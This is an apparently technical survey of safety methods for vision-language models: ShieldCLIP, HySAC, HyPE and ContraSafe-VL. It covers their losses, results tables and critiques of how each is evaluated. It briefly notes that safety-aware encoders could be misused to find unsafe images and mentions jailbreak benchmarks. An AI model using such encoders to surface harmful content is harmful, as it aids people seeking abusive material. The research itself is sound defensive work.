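NudeNet and Q16, the two classifiers that labelled ViSUv2's images, also judged the images in the generation tests. ShieldCLIP might therefore have learned to avoid what these classifiers detect rather than what people would call harmful. *UnsafeBench* (2024) also found that NudeNet recognises unsafe content less well in AI-generated images than in real ones.

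Poppi and colleagues therefore judged all the generated images again with LlavaGuard, which had not been used in the labelling. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built *LlavaGuard* by fine-tuning multimodal chat models on human-labelled images. It takes an image and a written safety policy, and outputs a verdict, a category of harm and a reason.

LlavaGuard's results differ a lot from those of the other two classifiers. With the original generator, it flagged 44.7% of the images from I2P's sexual prompts, while the other two flagged 24.1%. For hate prompts, it flagged only 16.1%, while they flagged 40.5%. It still ranked the methods similarly. Across I2P, it flagged 24.8% of images as harmful with the original encoder, 11.5% with Safe-CLIP and 1.8% with ShieldCLIP. This is good evidence that the improvement does not depend on the labelling classifiers.

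ShieldCLIP's advantage over Safe-CLIP is smaller with Stable Diffusion XL, a newer generator with two text encoders. On I2P prompts, NudeNet and Q16 flagged 33.6% of images with the original model, 8.2% with Safe-CLIP and 4.6% with ShieldCLIP. On ViSU prompts, Safe-CLIP was slightly safer than ShieldCLIP, with 1.6% of images flagged against 1.7%. LlavaGuard flagged 0.7% with Safe-CLIP and 1.5% with ShieldCLIP on the same prompts.

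Twenty people also compared pairs of images, one from ShieldCLIP and one from another method, without knowing which was which. They made 400 comparisons for each of the other methods, using prompts from ViSUv2. Against Safe-CLIP, ShieldCLIP received 88% of the preferences for safety and 76.5% for keeping the prompt's meaning, with ties split equally. The results were similar against SafeR-CLIP and SafetyDPO, a method that trains the image generator. The study left out DES, the method closest to ShieldCLIP on harmful rates. The question about meaning asked which image kept it "while remaining safe", so the two scores are not fully separate.

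The human safety judgments are hard to reconcile with the classifier results. Even if every vote for Safe-CLIP came from a tie, people judged ShieldCLIP's image safer in at least 76% of the comparisons. Yet NudeNet and Q16 flagged only 6.1% of Safe-CLIP's images on unsafe ViSUv2 prompts. People may have noticed milder signs of harm than the classifiers are meant to flag. If the classifiers instead missed plainly harmful images, all the rates of unsafe generation reported here are too low.

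### Real images and harmless searches

ShieldCLIP almost eliminates harmful results in searches involving real unsafe images. With images from NudeNet's data, pornographic web links and SMID, the rate of harmful results was at most 0.4% in either search direction, compared with 8% to 35% for Safe-CLIP.

These searches all started from unsafe captions or images. *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2025) also tested harmless queries, checking whether an encoder ranked the safe match or its unsafe counterpart higher. Safe-CLIP was less safe than the original CLIP on these queries. Redirection could cause this, because an unsafe image that moves close to a harmless photograph also moves close to the photograph's caption. ShieldCLIP redirects unsafe images to the same places, so it needs to be tested on harmless queries too.

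Descriptions by the chat model LLaVA improved less than search did. With ShieldCLIP's image encoder, the rate of harmful descriptions fell from 58.6% to 12.5% on the NudeNet images, from 32.4% to 6.2% on the pornographic links and from 8.8% to 2.5% on SMID. The remaining harm may arise because the losses act on a single summary embedding per image, while LLaVA uses a grid of embeddings that the training changes only indirectly.

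Separate labels also do not prevent inoffensive but wrong descriptions. Given the picture of a sink full of red liquid, LLaVA with ShieldCLIP's encoder described a spoon floating in a sink filled with water, and listed red as one of the sink's colours.

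## Keeping unsafe content recognisable with hyperbolic embeddings

Redirection makes an encoder less useful for content moderation, because moderators and filters have to detect unsafe content before they can remove or block it. Poppi and colleagues therefore built HySAC (Hyperbolic Safety-Aware CLIP), an encoder that keeps safe and unsafe content apart instead. They presented it in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025.

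In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) measured how well safe and unsafe prompts can still be told apart after redirection. They embedded 23,172 prompts, mostly safe and unsafe captions from ViSU, and checked whether each prompt's five nearest neighbours had the same safety label as the prompt. With the original CLIP, 78% of neighbours did. The figure was 60% with Safe-CLIP, not far above the roughly 50% expected by chance, and 91% with HySAC.

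The case for removal is strongest when the encoder feeds an image generator, which cannot refuse. An encoder that represents violence more clearly might then only lead to clearer pictures of violence. Awareness can also be misused, because an encoder that helps moderators find unsafe images helps everyone else find them too. The HySAC team planned to release its code without the option to steer searches towards unsafe content, but anyone with the model could add that option back.

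### Hyperbolic space

The circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius in hyperbolic space, rather than in proportion to it as in flat space. With a curvature of −1, a circle of radius 1 has a circumference of 7.4 instead of 6.3, and a circle of radius 10 has one of about 69,000 instead of 63. Hierarchies can also grow exponentially. If every category splits into two, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 categories. Hyperbolic space therefore has room for general concepts near the centre, called the origin, and for many specific ones farther out. For example, "a dog" would be closer to the origin than "a dog running on grass".

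This gives an embedding two useful properties, its direction and its distance from the origin. CLIP's cosine similarity uses only the direction. HySAC starts from CLIP's encoders, multiplies their output vectors by a learned number, and maps them onto a curved surface. A point $p$ on this surface consists of an ordinary vector $\tilde p$ and one extra coordinate $p_0 = \sqrt{1/\kappa + \lVert \tilde p \rVert^2}$. The distance between two points is

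$$d(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}} \operatorname{arcosh}\left(\kappa\,(p_0 q_0 - \tilde p \cdot \tilde q)\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the curvature. Training adjusts $\kappa$ between 0.1 and 10, starting from 1.

HySAC trains on ViSU's quadruplets and aims to place their four parts in this order:

$$t \ll v \ll t^* \ll v^*$$

Here ≪ means "closer to the origin than". The safe caption $t$ is closest to the origin, followed by the safe image $v$, the unsafe caption $t^*$ and the unsafe image $v^*$. Each caption comes before its image because a caption leaves out details that an image has to show. Safe content comes before unsafe content because Poppi and colleagues treat the unsafe version as a special case of the safe one.

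Treating safe content as more general than unsafe content is best understood as a convenient layout that the training imposes, because it makes sense only for some pairs. A man forging invoices at his desk is a special case of a man working at his desk, but a gun next to a child is not a special case of a bundt cake next to some fruit. A photograph of one particular picnic is also hardly more general than a caption about a fight.

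### The contrastive loss

HySAC uses a form of InfoNCE with negative distance in place of cosine similarity. For safe images and their captions, the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}}(v, t) = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp(-d(v_i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d(v_i, t_k)/\tau)}$$

The paper's formula omits the minus signs before the distances, but the text requires them. Without them, the loss would push matching items apart.

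The full contrastive loss covers four pairings:

$$L_{\text{con}}(v, t) + L_{\text{con}}(v^*, t^*) + L_{\text{con}}(v, t^*) + L_{\text{con}}(v^*, t)$$

The last two terms pull safe and unsafe content together. In $L_{\text{con}}(v, t^*)$, the safe image and the unsafe caption are a positive pair, as in Safe-CLIP's redirection. HySAC has no frozen copies, so the safe image can move towards the unsafe caption as well. Nothing in the contrastive loss pushes an unsafe item away from its own safe counterpart, so the separation has to come from outside that loss.

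### Entailment cones

It comes from the entailment loss, which gives each general item a cone that opens away from the origin and penalises the more specific item if it lies outside. For a cone with its tip at $q$, the angle between the axis and the edge is

$$\omega(q) = \arcsin\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert \tilde q \rVert}\right)$$

To check whether $p$ is inside, one measures the angle $\phi(p, q)$ at the tip, between the direction straight outwards and the direction to $p$. The loss is

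$$L_{\text{ent}}(p, q) = \max(0,\; \phi(p, q) - \eta\,\omega(q))$$

where $\eta$ widens or narrows the cone and is normally 1. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\lVert \tilde q \rVert = 0.5$, the cone's angle is 23.6 degrees. A point at 20 degrees costs nothing, while a point at 40 degrees costs 16.4 degrees, or 0.29 in radians.

Every point inside such a cone is farther from the origin than the cone's tip, so constraining the angles also orders the points by distance. HySAC uses three of these losses to place the safe image in the safe caption's cone, the unsafe caption in the safe image's cone, and the unsafe image in the unsafe caption's cone.

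The contrastive loss works against this order. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, show why, using the hyperbolic law of cosines. For two points at distances $\rho_p$ and $\rho_q$ from the origin, separated by an angle $\theta$, and with $\kappa = 1$,

$$\cosh d(p, q) = \cosh(\rho_q - \rho_p) + \sinh\rho_p \sinh\rho_q\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

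The contrastive loss penalises a difference in distance from the origin even when two items point in exactly the same direction. Suppose an unsafe caption is at distance 0.7, in the same direction as its safe image at 0.5, and another safe image is also at 0.5 but 60 degrees away. Moving the caption in to 0.5 reduces its distance to its own image from 0.20 to 0, but its distance to the other image only from 0.65 to 0.52. This lowers the loss and removes the separation between the unsafe caption and its safe image.

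Luo and colleagues avoid the conflict in their model, AURORA, by using only direction to match images and captions. They did not design AURORA for safety, but the same change might help HySAC.

### Which losses separate safe from unsafe

Poppi and colleagues trained two reduced versions of HySAC. The table shows how often the correct item ranked first in a search. For unsafe queries, the candidates included safe and unsafe items.

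| Training losses | Unsafe caption finds its safe image | Unsafe image finds its safe caption | Safe caption finds its image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive losses only | 4.1% | 5.5% | 52.3% |
| All except the cone between safe and unsafe | 1.4% | 7.4% | 51.0% |
| Full HySAC | 30.5% | 42.1% | 49.8% |

With the contrastive losses alone, HySAC does worse than Safe-CLIP on unsafe queries. Adding cones only between captions and images doesn't help much. The large gain comes from adding the cone between the safe image and the unsafe caption, which also lowers scores on safe queries by one or two points.

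Even without any cones, the contrastive losses placed the correct safe image among the first ten results for 49.0% of unsafe captions, compared with 62.8% for the full model. The contrastive losses seem to bring the right scene near the top, and the cones then let the model rank the safe version above the unsafe one.

These search results support the explanation only indirectly. A plot of the embeddings' distances from the origin is more direct evidence. In the full HySAC, the distance distributions for the four kinds of content in ViSU peak at four different values, whereas CLIP and Safe-CLIP show no such separation.

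### Moving a query towards the origin

To get safe results, HySAC moves the query straight towards the origin and stops at a distance typical of safe content. The query's direction from the origin stays the same, so it should still describe a similar scene.

Suppose the caption about a fight at a picnic is 0.6 from the origin. The picture of the fight is 0.7 from the origin, at an angle of 20 degrees to the caption, and the picture of the peaceful picnic is 0.4 from the origin, at an angle of 25 degrees to the caption. With $\kappa = 1$, the caption is 0.26 from the fight and 0.30 from the picnic, so a search with the caption as the query returns the fight. If the query is moved straight towards the origin until it is 0.4 away, it is 0.36 from the fight and 0.18 from the picnic, so the search returns the picnic. The same move would not change the result in CLIP, because cosine similarity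 ignores length. A moderator who wants to find the unsafe image can move the query outwards instead.

| Encoder | Unsafe caption finds safe image | Unsafe image finds safe caption | Unsafe caption finds unsafe image | Unsafe image finds unsafe caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.0% | 4.6% | 68.4% | 67.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.0% | 19.1% | 47.7% | 32.1% |
| HySAC | 30.5% | 42.1% | 81.1% | 80.5% |

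HySAC is best at both tasks, which no encoder with a single fixed ranking could be. The comparison somewhat favours HySAC, though, because its queries are moved inwards when safe results count as correct and outwards when unsafe ones do, while the other encoders' queries are not adjusted. A fairer comparison would be with the original CLIP plus a classifier that removes unsafe or safe candidates on request.

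On real unsafe images from NudeNet, pornographic web links and SMID, HySAC returned safe images for 80% to 96% of unsafe captions, compared with 83% to 93% for Safe-CLIP. The improvement was larger for searches that started from an unsafe image, where HySAC returned safe captions 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 66% to 76% for Safe-CLIP. None of these real images has a matching safe counterpart, so the test couldn't measure relevance, and an encoder that returned the same safe caption for every image would score 100%. In later tests for ShieldCLIP, Poppi and colleagues found HySAC much weaker at image-to-text search on generated images.

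HySAC classified ordinary images about as accurately as CLIP. On five zero-shot classification tests, it beat CLIP on three and scored at most two points lower on the others. But these tests do not cover fine distinctions such as those between species of flower, where Safe-CLIP lost 34 points.

### Distance as a classifier

Since unsafe content is farther from the origin, a threshold on that distance can be used to classify content as safe or unsafe. Poppi and colleagues report that HySAC detected 99.5% of 1,000 NudeNet images, compared with 97.3% for a classifier built on the original CLIP and 91.2% for the NudeNet classifier. On a mixed set of 237 safe and 205 unsafe images, they report 78.9% accuracy for HySAC and 76.9% for each of the other two classifiers.

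The two results for HySAC use different thresholds:

| Threshold | NudeNet images detected | Accuracy on the mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 99.5% | 59.7% |
| 0.53 | 89.2% | 78.5% |
| 0.54 | 59.6% | 75.4% |

A working filter needs a single threshold, and at 0.53 HySAC detects fewer NudeNet images than either alternative. The steep drop from one row to the next also suggests that distance separates safe and unsafe images only slightly.

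The figures for the mixed set are also inconsistent. HySAC's reported error rates of 16.5% for safe images and 6.8% for unsafe ones would give an accuracy of 88%. The CLIP-based classifier's rates of 0.1% and 11.0% would give 95%. If the error rates are right, the CLIP-based classifier is more accurate overall. That would weaken the case for HySAC as a detector, because a moderator could leave CLIP unchanged and train a small classifier on its embeddings. HySAC's advantage is that it can also steer the search.

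The evidence is stronger for text. Maljkovic and colleagues built a prompt detector, HyPE, on HySAC's text encoder. It learns a radius $R$ from safe ViSU captions, keeping $R$ small while penalising safe captions that fall outside it, and flags any prompt farther than $R$ from the origin. On ViSU's test captions, HyPE had an F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, of 0.98, while the best of five other detectors reached 0.75. HySAC had already trained on unsafe ViSU captions, so other data provides a fairer test. HyPE caught 66% of a set of 340 harmful I2P prompts and flagged 1% of harmless COCO captions. The best rival caught 65% of the harmful prompts but flagged 39% of the harmless captions.

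### How much the curvature matters

Poppi and colleagues also trained a version of HySAC in flat space. It found the safe image for 2.1% of unsafe captions and the safe caption for 0.0% of unsafe images. They conclude that hyperbolic space is better suited to the task. But they trained the flat version with the hyperbolic model's settings, and a score of 0.0% looks more like failed training than a limit of flat space. Hyperbolic space is also not enough by itself, since training with Safe-CLIP's losses in hyperbolic space gave only 5.1% and 9.8%, lower than the scores of ordinary Safe-CLIP.

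*Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) found that three other families of hyperbolic models, MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP, make little use of their curvature. Their embeddings stayed so close to the origin that the curvature distorted distances by at most 2.2%. Many cones had also opened to 90 degrees or nearly so. Lowering the curvature widens the cones, which reduces the entailment loss without teaching the model any order.

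HySAC was not among the audited models, but its sensitivity to $\eta$ suggests that its curvature fell too. With cones 1.5 times as wide, its scores on unsafe queries were 4.0% and 6.6%, about the same as with no cones. Widening a 24-degree cone to 36 degrees would still keep unsafe content farther out, but widening a 90-degree cone to 135 degrees would not.

The other detail is the formula for how far to move a query. For content of type $X$, with an average distance $\mu_X$ from the origin, the target distance is

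$$\tau_X = \mu_X + \tanh\left(\frac{\mu_X - 0.8}{\kappa}\right) + 1$$

The classification thresholds suggest average distances of around 0.5. With $\kappa = 1$, the formula would give a target of 1.21, far beyond where the embeddings seem to be. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the lowest value allowed, it gives 0.505, which is sensible. At that curvature, the space around the embeddings would be almost flat, and their cones would all be 90 degrees wide.

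The four peaks show that HySAC still learned an order. Its success may come mostly from using embedding length to represent safety, which a well-tuned flat model might do equally well.

### Use with generators and chat models

Yousaf and colleagues, who developed SafeR-CLIP, object that hyperbolic approaches are "currently incompatible with downstream applications". The HySAC team partly concedes this, writing that anyone using HySAC with Stable Diffusion would have to adapt the network that draws the image. Safe-CLIP avoids this problem through its frozen copies of CLIP, which HySAC lacks. Tobia Poppi, the first author of the HySAC paper, returned to redirection a year later as a joint first author of ShieldCLIP, which aims to stay compatible with systems built on CLIP. The ShieldCLIP tests include HySAC in search but not in image generation or with LLaVA.

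Maljkovic and colleagues generated images with HySAC's text encoder inside Stable Diffusion, using the encoder's output from before the hyperbolic mapping. They argue that the encoder is suitable because its output resembles CLIP's, with an average similarity of 0.91 on a measure called CKA. But most of that average comes from the padding that fills unused space after short prompts. For the words themselves, the similarity is 0.78, compared with 0.99 for Safe-CLIP. CKA is also unaffected by rotations, but a generator would not work correctly with rotated embeddings. Stable Diffusion runs with HySAC's encoder, but these scores are weak evidence of how well the images follow their prompts.

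The main system avoids the problem by putting HySAC in front of an unchanged generator. HyPE flags harmful prompts, and a second component finds the words most responsible and replaces them, for instance changing "naked" to "clothed". The generator then processes the new prompt with its own encoder. After the mildest form of rewriting, 65% of flagged ViSU prompts passed the detector. Deleting the words instead raised this to 85%.

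Rewriting worked less well for image search. With 3,702 unsafe captions as queries, the original CLIP never returned a safe image first. After rewriting, it did so about 49% of the time. An operator who can refuse requests would do better to block flagged prompts.

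## Contrasting images in preference training of multimodal chat models

A chat model can refuse a request or explain what is wrong with it, so nobody has to move or rewrite unsafe inputs before they reach it. But the model must choose an answer that fits both the question and the image. Wu and colleagues built ContraSafe-VL to train this choice, using a loss that other researchers had developed to stop chat models from describing things that are not in the image.

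### Two ways to misjudge an image

A model can miss a danger that only the image shows, such as the riot in the event-planning example. It can also refuse a harmless request because the image looks sensitive, as with the article against domestic violence. Making a model more cautious reduces the first error but tends to increase the second. Palaskar and colleagues found the same trade-off when they made Gemini 1.5 less cautious. Changing its instructions cut its refusals of borderline requests from 62.4% to 10.4%, but also cut its refusals of unsafe requests from 90.8% to 53.9%.

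To reduce both errors, a model has to use the image to interpret the question. *CSR-Bench* (2026) tested 16 recent models and found that they strongly favour the text when it competes with the image. Even when a model refuses correctly, it may not have used the image. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how to transport "these items" from the Mexican border to the United States. The model responded safely when the image showed drugs, but it also failed to help when the image showed a suitcase. The team replaced the images in the same way for ten unsafe requests that the model had handled correctly, and the model's pass rate fell by half, though ten requests are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

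### What preferences between answers leave out

The usual way to train on preferences is DPO, which compares two answers to the same question $q$ about the same image $m$. It measures how far training has changed the probability of an answer $y$, using a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as the reference:

$$r_\theta(y; m, q) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m, q)}$$

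This log-ratio is 0 at the start of training and rises as the answer becomes more likely. With a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\, d_{\text{answers}}), \qquad d_{\text{answers}} = r_\theta(y^+; m, q) - r_\theta(y^-; m, q)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is the strength. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

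The image is the same on both sides of the comparison, so the loss contains no information about what a different image would have changed. *PEA-DPO* (2026) makes this explicit by splitting the model's preference into a part that comes from the question alone and a part, $\Delta_m$, that the image adds:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m, q)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid m, q)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid q)} + \Delta_m$$

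The DPO loss depends on the total reward margin between the preferred and rejected responses, regardless of how much of that margin comes from the question and how much from the image. A model that gets a margin of 3 from the question and 0 from the image has the same loss as one that gets 1 from the question and 2 from the image.

The *SPA-VL* dataset shows how easily this can happen in safety training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues collected 100,788 examples for it, each with a question, an image, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. They searched a web collection for images related to 53 kinds of harm and had Google's Gemini models write three prompts for each image. Twelve models supplied the answers. GPT-4V compared two answers to each prompt for harmlessness and helpfulness, then compared them again in the opposite order to avoid favouring whichever came first.

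One question in SPA-VL is what twisted pleasure there is in orchestrating an act of terror, and a model can pick the better answer without the image. Li and colleagues criticize the dataset for this weak connection between text and images. Judging by an automatic classifier, many of the comparisons also aren't about safety. It flagged 11.7% of the chosen answers in the training set as unsafe and 42.2% of the rejected ones, so even the rejected answer counted as safe in about 58% of pairs.

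Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested in *mDPO* whether DPO uses the images. They trained a small chat model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 preference examples, then repeated the training with every image removed. The model trained without images scored about the same, possibly slightly better, on MMHalBench, a test of whether answers are true to the picture. More preference data did not help DPO either.

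### Keeping the answer and changing the image

The mDPO team's remedy was to add a second comparison, conditional preference optimization (CoPO). It keeps the question and the answer fixed and compares two images. Wu and colleagues use the same loss with their visual contrast pairs:

$$L_{\text{CoPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\, d_{\text{images}}), \qquad d_{\text{images}} = r_\theta(y; m, q) - r_\theta(y; m', q)$$

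Here $y$ is the chosen answer for image $m$, and $m'$ is the other image in the pair, for which $y$ is wrong. The full objective is $L_{\text{DPO}} + L_{\text{CoPO}}$.

Suppose the answer is a refusal to help plan the event, the matching image shows the riot, and the other image shows a street festival. The strength is 0.1, as in mDPO. After some training, the refusal is about 55 times as likely as before with the riot (a log-ratio of 4), but only about 2.7 times as likely with the festival (a log-ratio of 1). The difference between the log-ratios is 3. Multiplying it by the strength gives 0.3, so the loss is −log σ(0.3) = 0.554.

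For a helpful plan, the festival is the matching image. The plan might have a log-ratio of 2 with the festival and −3 with the riot. The difference is 5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. Training with this loss therefore makes refusals more specific to the riot and help more specific to the festival.

A model that ignores the image cannot lower either loss. If training makes it refuse everything, the refusal might have a log-ratio of 4 with both images, and the plan might have a log-ratio of −3 with both. For each response, the difference between the two images' log-ratios is 0, so each loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693, the same as before training. A model that learned to help with everything would have the same losses.

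This calculation assumes that the starting model also ignored the image, because log-ratios measure change from the starting model. A starting model that already distinguished the riot from the festival would also begin at a loss of 0.693, and training would push it to widen the gap even if the gap was already large enough.

The formula is InfoNCE, a contrastive loss used for encoders, with two candidate images, the log-ratio in place of cosine similarity, and a temperature of $1/\beta$ (10 in this example). But neither image is always the positive, so the loss does not tend to merge safe and unsafe content.

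However, the loss can fall while the right answer becomes less likely. For example, log-ratios of −5 and −8 also differ by 3, so they also give a loss of 0.554. DPO has the same weakness. mDPO adds an "anchor", a term that penalises the model if the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. Wu and colleagues instead add the ordinary SFT loss with a weight of 0.1, which should have a similar effect.

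### From hallucination to safety

mDPO was meant to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes things that the image doesn't show. On MMHalBench, which scores answers from 0 to 6, Bunny scored 2.28 with DPO and 2.96 with mDPO. Removing the image comparison lowered the score to 2.36, while removing the anchor lowered it to 2.50. The largest gain was on questions with a false premise about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17.

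The mDPO team used a random crop of the original as the rejected image. This worked better than an unrelated picture, which scored 2.81, probably because it was too easy to reject. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, object that a crop is also easy to reject, because it is always the worse image and a model can learn to reject odd-looking pictures without checking them against the answer.

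The S-VCO method uses pairs of images that differ in a detail, such as a dog in one and a cat in the other. Each image has its own correct answer, which is wrong for the other image. The loss also includes a version of the input with no image. The correct answer should gain more probability with the matching image than with no image, and more with no image than with the contradictory image.

Training in both directions improved LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B by an average of 8.6% across nine measures, compared with 6.0% for training in one direction. ContraSafe-VL uses mDPO's simpler loss but also trains in both directions. This matters even more in safety training, because a model that always treated the riot as the worse image could simply become more reluctant to answer.

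### How much plain DPO gets from paired data

If a dataset already contains the same question with two images and two different answers, an image loss might add little. Let $y_R$ be the refusal, which is right for the riot $m$, and $y_P$ the plan, which is right for the festival $m'$. Suppose each is the rejected answer for the other image. Leaving out $q$, the two differences that DPO tries to increase add up to

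$$[r(y_R; m) - r(y_P; m)] + [r(y_P; m') - r(y_R; m')]$$

Reordering the four terms gives

$$[r(y_R; m) - r(y_R; m')] + [r(y_P; m') - r(y_P; m)]$$

CoPO is designed to increase these two differences. The losses are not identical, because each applies $\log\sigma$ to its differences separately, but plain DPO on such data already penalises a model for ignoring the image. For the model that refuses everything, with log-ratios of 4 for the refusal and −3 for the plan, the DPO losses are 0.403 for the riot and 1.103 for the festival. Their sum is 1.506, which is higher than the 1.386 at the start of training.

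*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, SymMPO, on this arrangement. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, SymMPO reduced the hallucination rate on MMHalBench to 42.7%, compared with 50.0% for mDPO and 49.0% for DPO. SymMPO also includes other terms, but its rate rose to 50.0% without the swapped answers.

The S-VCO experiments also suggest that more than half of the method's improvement comes from the paired data and the rest from the image loss. On average, S-VCO improved two models by 12.2% and 8.6%, while plain DPO with the paired data improved them by 7.5% and 4.7%. DPO with an ordinary preference dataset changed them by less than 1%.

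Liu and colleagues also have a theoretical objection to CoPO. In the derivation of DPO, the reward for an answer is $\beta r_\theta(y; m, q) + \beta \log Z(m, q)$, where $Z$ depends on the image and the question but not on the answer. When two answers share an image, $Z$ cancels. When one answer is compared under two images, the difference in rewards is

$$\beta\left[r_\theta(y; m, q) - r_\theta(y; m', q)\right] + \beta \log \frac{Z(m, q)}{Z(m', q)}$$

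CoPO drops the last term, which is impractical to calculate because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) replaced DPO with an image comparison of this kind. The average score on five tests of visual accuracy fell by 1.97 points with generated images and by 0.56 with edited ones.

That is a fair argument against replacing DPO with CoPO, but Wu and colleagues use both. In Deng and colleagues' tests with edited images, mDPO, which also combines the two, beat plain DPO by 1.62 points on one model and 0.16 on another. Some of that advantage may come from mDPO's anchor. Because of the missing term, CoPO is not a strict extension of DPO, but it can still be a useful loss.

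ContraSafe-VL gives plain DPO less help than it could, because it doesn't swap the answers. Nine models answered each request, and two reward models, which are models trained to score answers, rated them for harmlessness and helpfulness. After putting the two scores on a common scale as $\hat h$ and $\hat u$, Wu and colleagues combined them:

$$S = \lambda \hat h + (1 - \lambda)\hat u$$

with $\lambda$ = 0.8 for two of the models they trained and 0.9 for the third. The answer with the highest score became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other eight. For the riot, DPO might therefore compare a good refusal with a slightly worse refusal, which says little about the image. CoPO fills this gap, but using the other image's chosen answer as the rejected one might fill much of it without a new loss. Their ablations do not include that option.

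Li and colleagues' blind preference optimization also gets information about the image from answers alone, by adding a rejected answer that the model wrote without seeing the image. In their safety test, LLaVA's rate of safe answers rose from 0.61 to 0.82 with DPO and to 0.89 with the additional rejected answers.

### Safety results on three models

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 20,000 ContraSafe-VL examples each. They then trained a separate copy of each fine-tuned model on each of five preference datasets: ContraSafe-VL, RLHF-V, MM-RLHF, SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V. Only the ContraSafe-VL runs used CoPO.

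The eight safety benchmarks contain unsafe requests. Some are obviously dangerous, while others can be recognised as dangerous only from the image and text together. A model called SingGuard-8B judged whether each answer was harmless. The table shows the percentage of harmless answers, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Preference data | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
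|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.49 | 80.84 | 92.03 |
| RLHF-V | 87.18 | 89.36 | 90.23 |
| MM-RLHF | 95.46 | 93.94 | 93.03 |
| SPA-VL | 93.77 | 94.58 | 95.27 |
| Safe RLHF-V | 93.71 | 96.14 | 94.77 |
| ContraSafe-VL | 96.89 | 96.93 | 96.35 |

ContraSafe-VL has the highest average on every model. It leads the next-best method on each by 1.43, 0.79 and 1.08 points, which is still meaningful when so few harmful answers remain. On Qwen2-VL, for example, the share of harmful answers falls from 4.54% to 3.11%, a reduction of nearly a third. Wu and colleagues emphasise its leads of 6 to 10 points over RLHF-V, but RLHF-V is a weak baseline here because it was built to reduce hallucination.

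The pattern across benchmarks fits the purpose of the training better than the averages do:

| Benchmark | Data | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSBench | ContraSafe-VL | 96.52 | 96.39 | 98.26 |
| VLSBench | Best rival | 92.37 | 92.59 | 95.54 |
| SIUO | ContraSafe-VL | 98.80 | 98.80 | 98.80 |
| SIUO | Best rival | 96.99 | 96.99 | 98.80 |
| JailBreakV | ContraSafe-VL | 85.00 | 86.07 | 79.64 |
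| JailBreakV | Best rival | 82.86 | 87.14 | 84.29 |

ContraSafe-VL's largest consistent gains are on *VLSBench*, where the text of the requests doesn't reveal the danger. It also led in all six of the benchmark's harm categories, including privacy and self-harm, which have few examples in the training data. On JailBreakV, which collects attacks designed to bypass safety training, it scored below Safe RLHF-V on InternVL3.5 and 4.65 points below SPA-VL on Qwen3-VL. Contrasting two images probably does little to prepare a model for a manipulative prompt.

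SIUO should be the best test of the method because each of its texts and images is safe on its own, but the original Qwen2-VL already scored 91.16% on it. The safety score leaves little room for improvement because it counts any harmless answer, even when the model fails to recognize the danger.

The judge, SingGuard-8B, is also not fully independent of the training data, because it was one of the three models that voted on whether each ContraSafe-VL pair was safe. Its mistakes could therefore affect both the training data and the results, although the problem is limited because it did not choose the preferred answers. The comparison changes both the data and the loss, so it can't show how much of the lead comes from CoPO.

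### Over-refusal and general ability

A model that refused everything would score close to 100% on all eight safety benchmarks. Wu and colleagues therefore measured over-refusal on harmless requests with sensitive-looking images from MOSSBench and Palaskar and colleagues' test set. Gemma-4-31B, another of the three models that had voted on the pairs, judged whether each answer was a refusal.

They report that training on ContraSafe-VL gave all three models higher safety scores and lower over-refusal than training on the rival datasets. After training on ContraSafe-VL, Qwen2-VL refused 6.26% of the harmless requests. The lower over-refusal is the more important result for the method, because greater caution alone could raise safety scores but could not also reduce over-refusal.

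Still, separate sets of safe and unsafe requests do not test the trained skill directly, because a model could do well on both by learning which topics are dangerous. A stricter test would ask the same question with two images and count a success only if both answers were right. Wu and colleagues cite two test sets with such pairs, VSCBench and the one by Zhou and colleagues, but do not evaluate on either.

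General ability changed little, as measured by the average score on MMStar (visual reasoning), RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) and MathVision (mathematics). The average fell from 46.92 to 45.96 for Qwen2-VL, rose from 56.82 to 57.64 for InternVL3.5 and fell from 66.27 to 65.72 for Qwen3-VL. ContraSafe-VL preserved more ability than all four rival methods on InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, but three of the four preserved more on Qwen2-VL.

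### Removing the pairs or replacing the edited images

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the visual contrast by training Qwen2-VL with plain DPO, without the visual pairs or CoPO. The full method balanced safety and over-refusal better than plain DPO, especially at high levels of safety.

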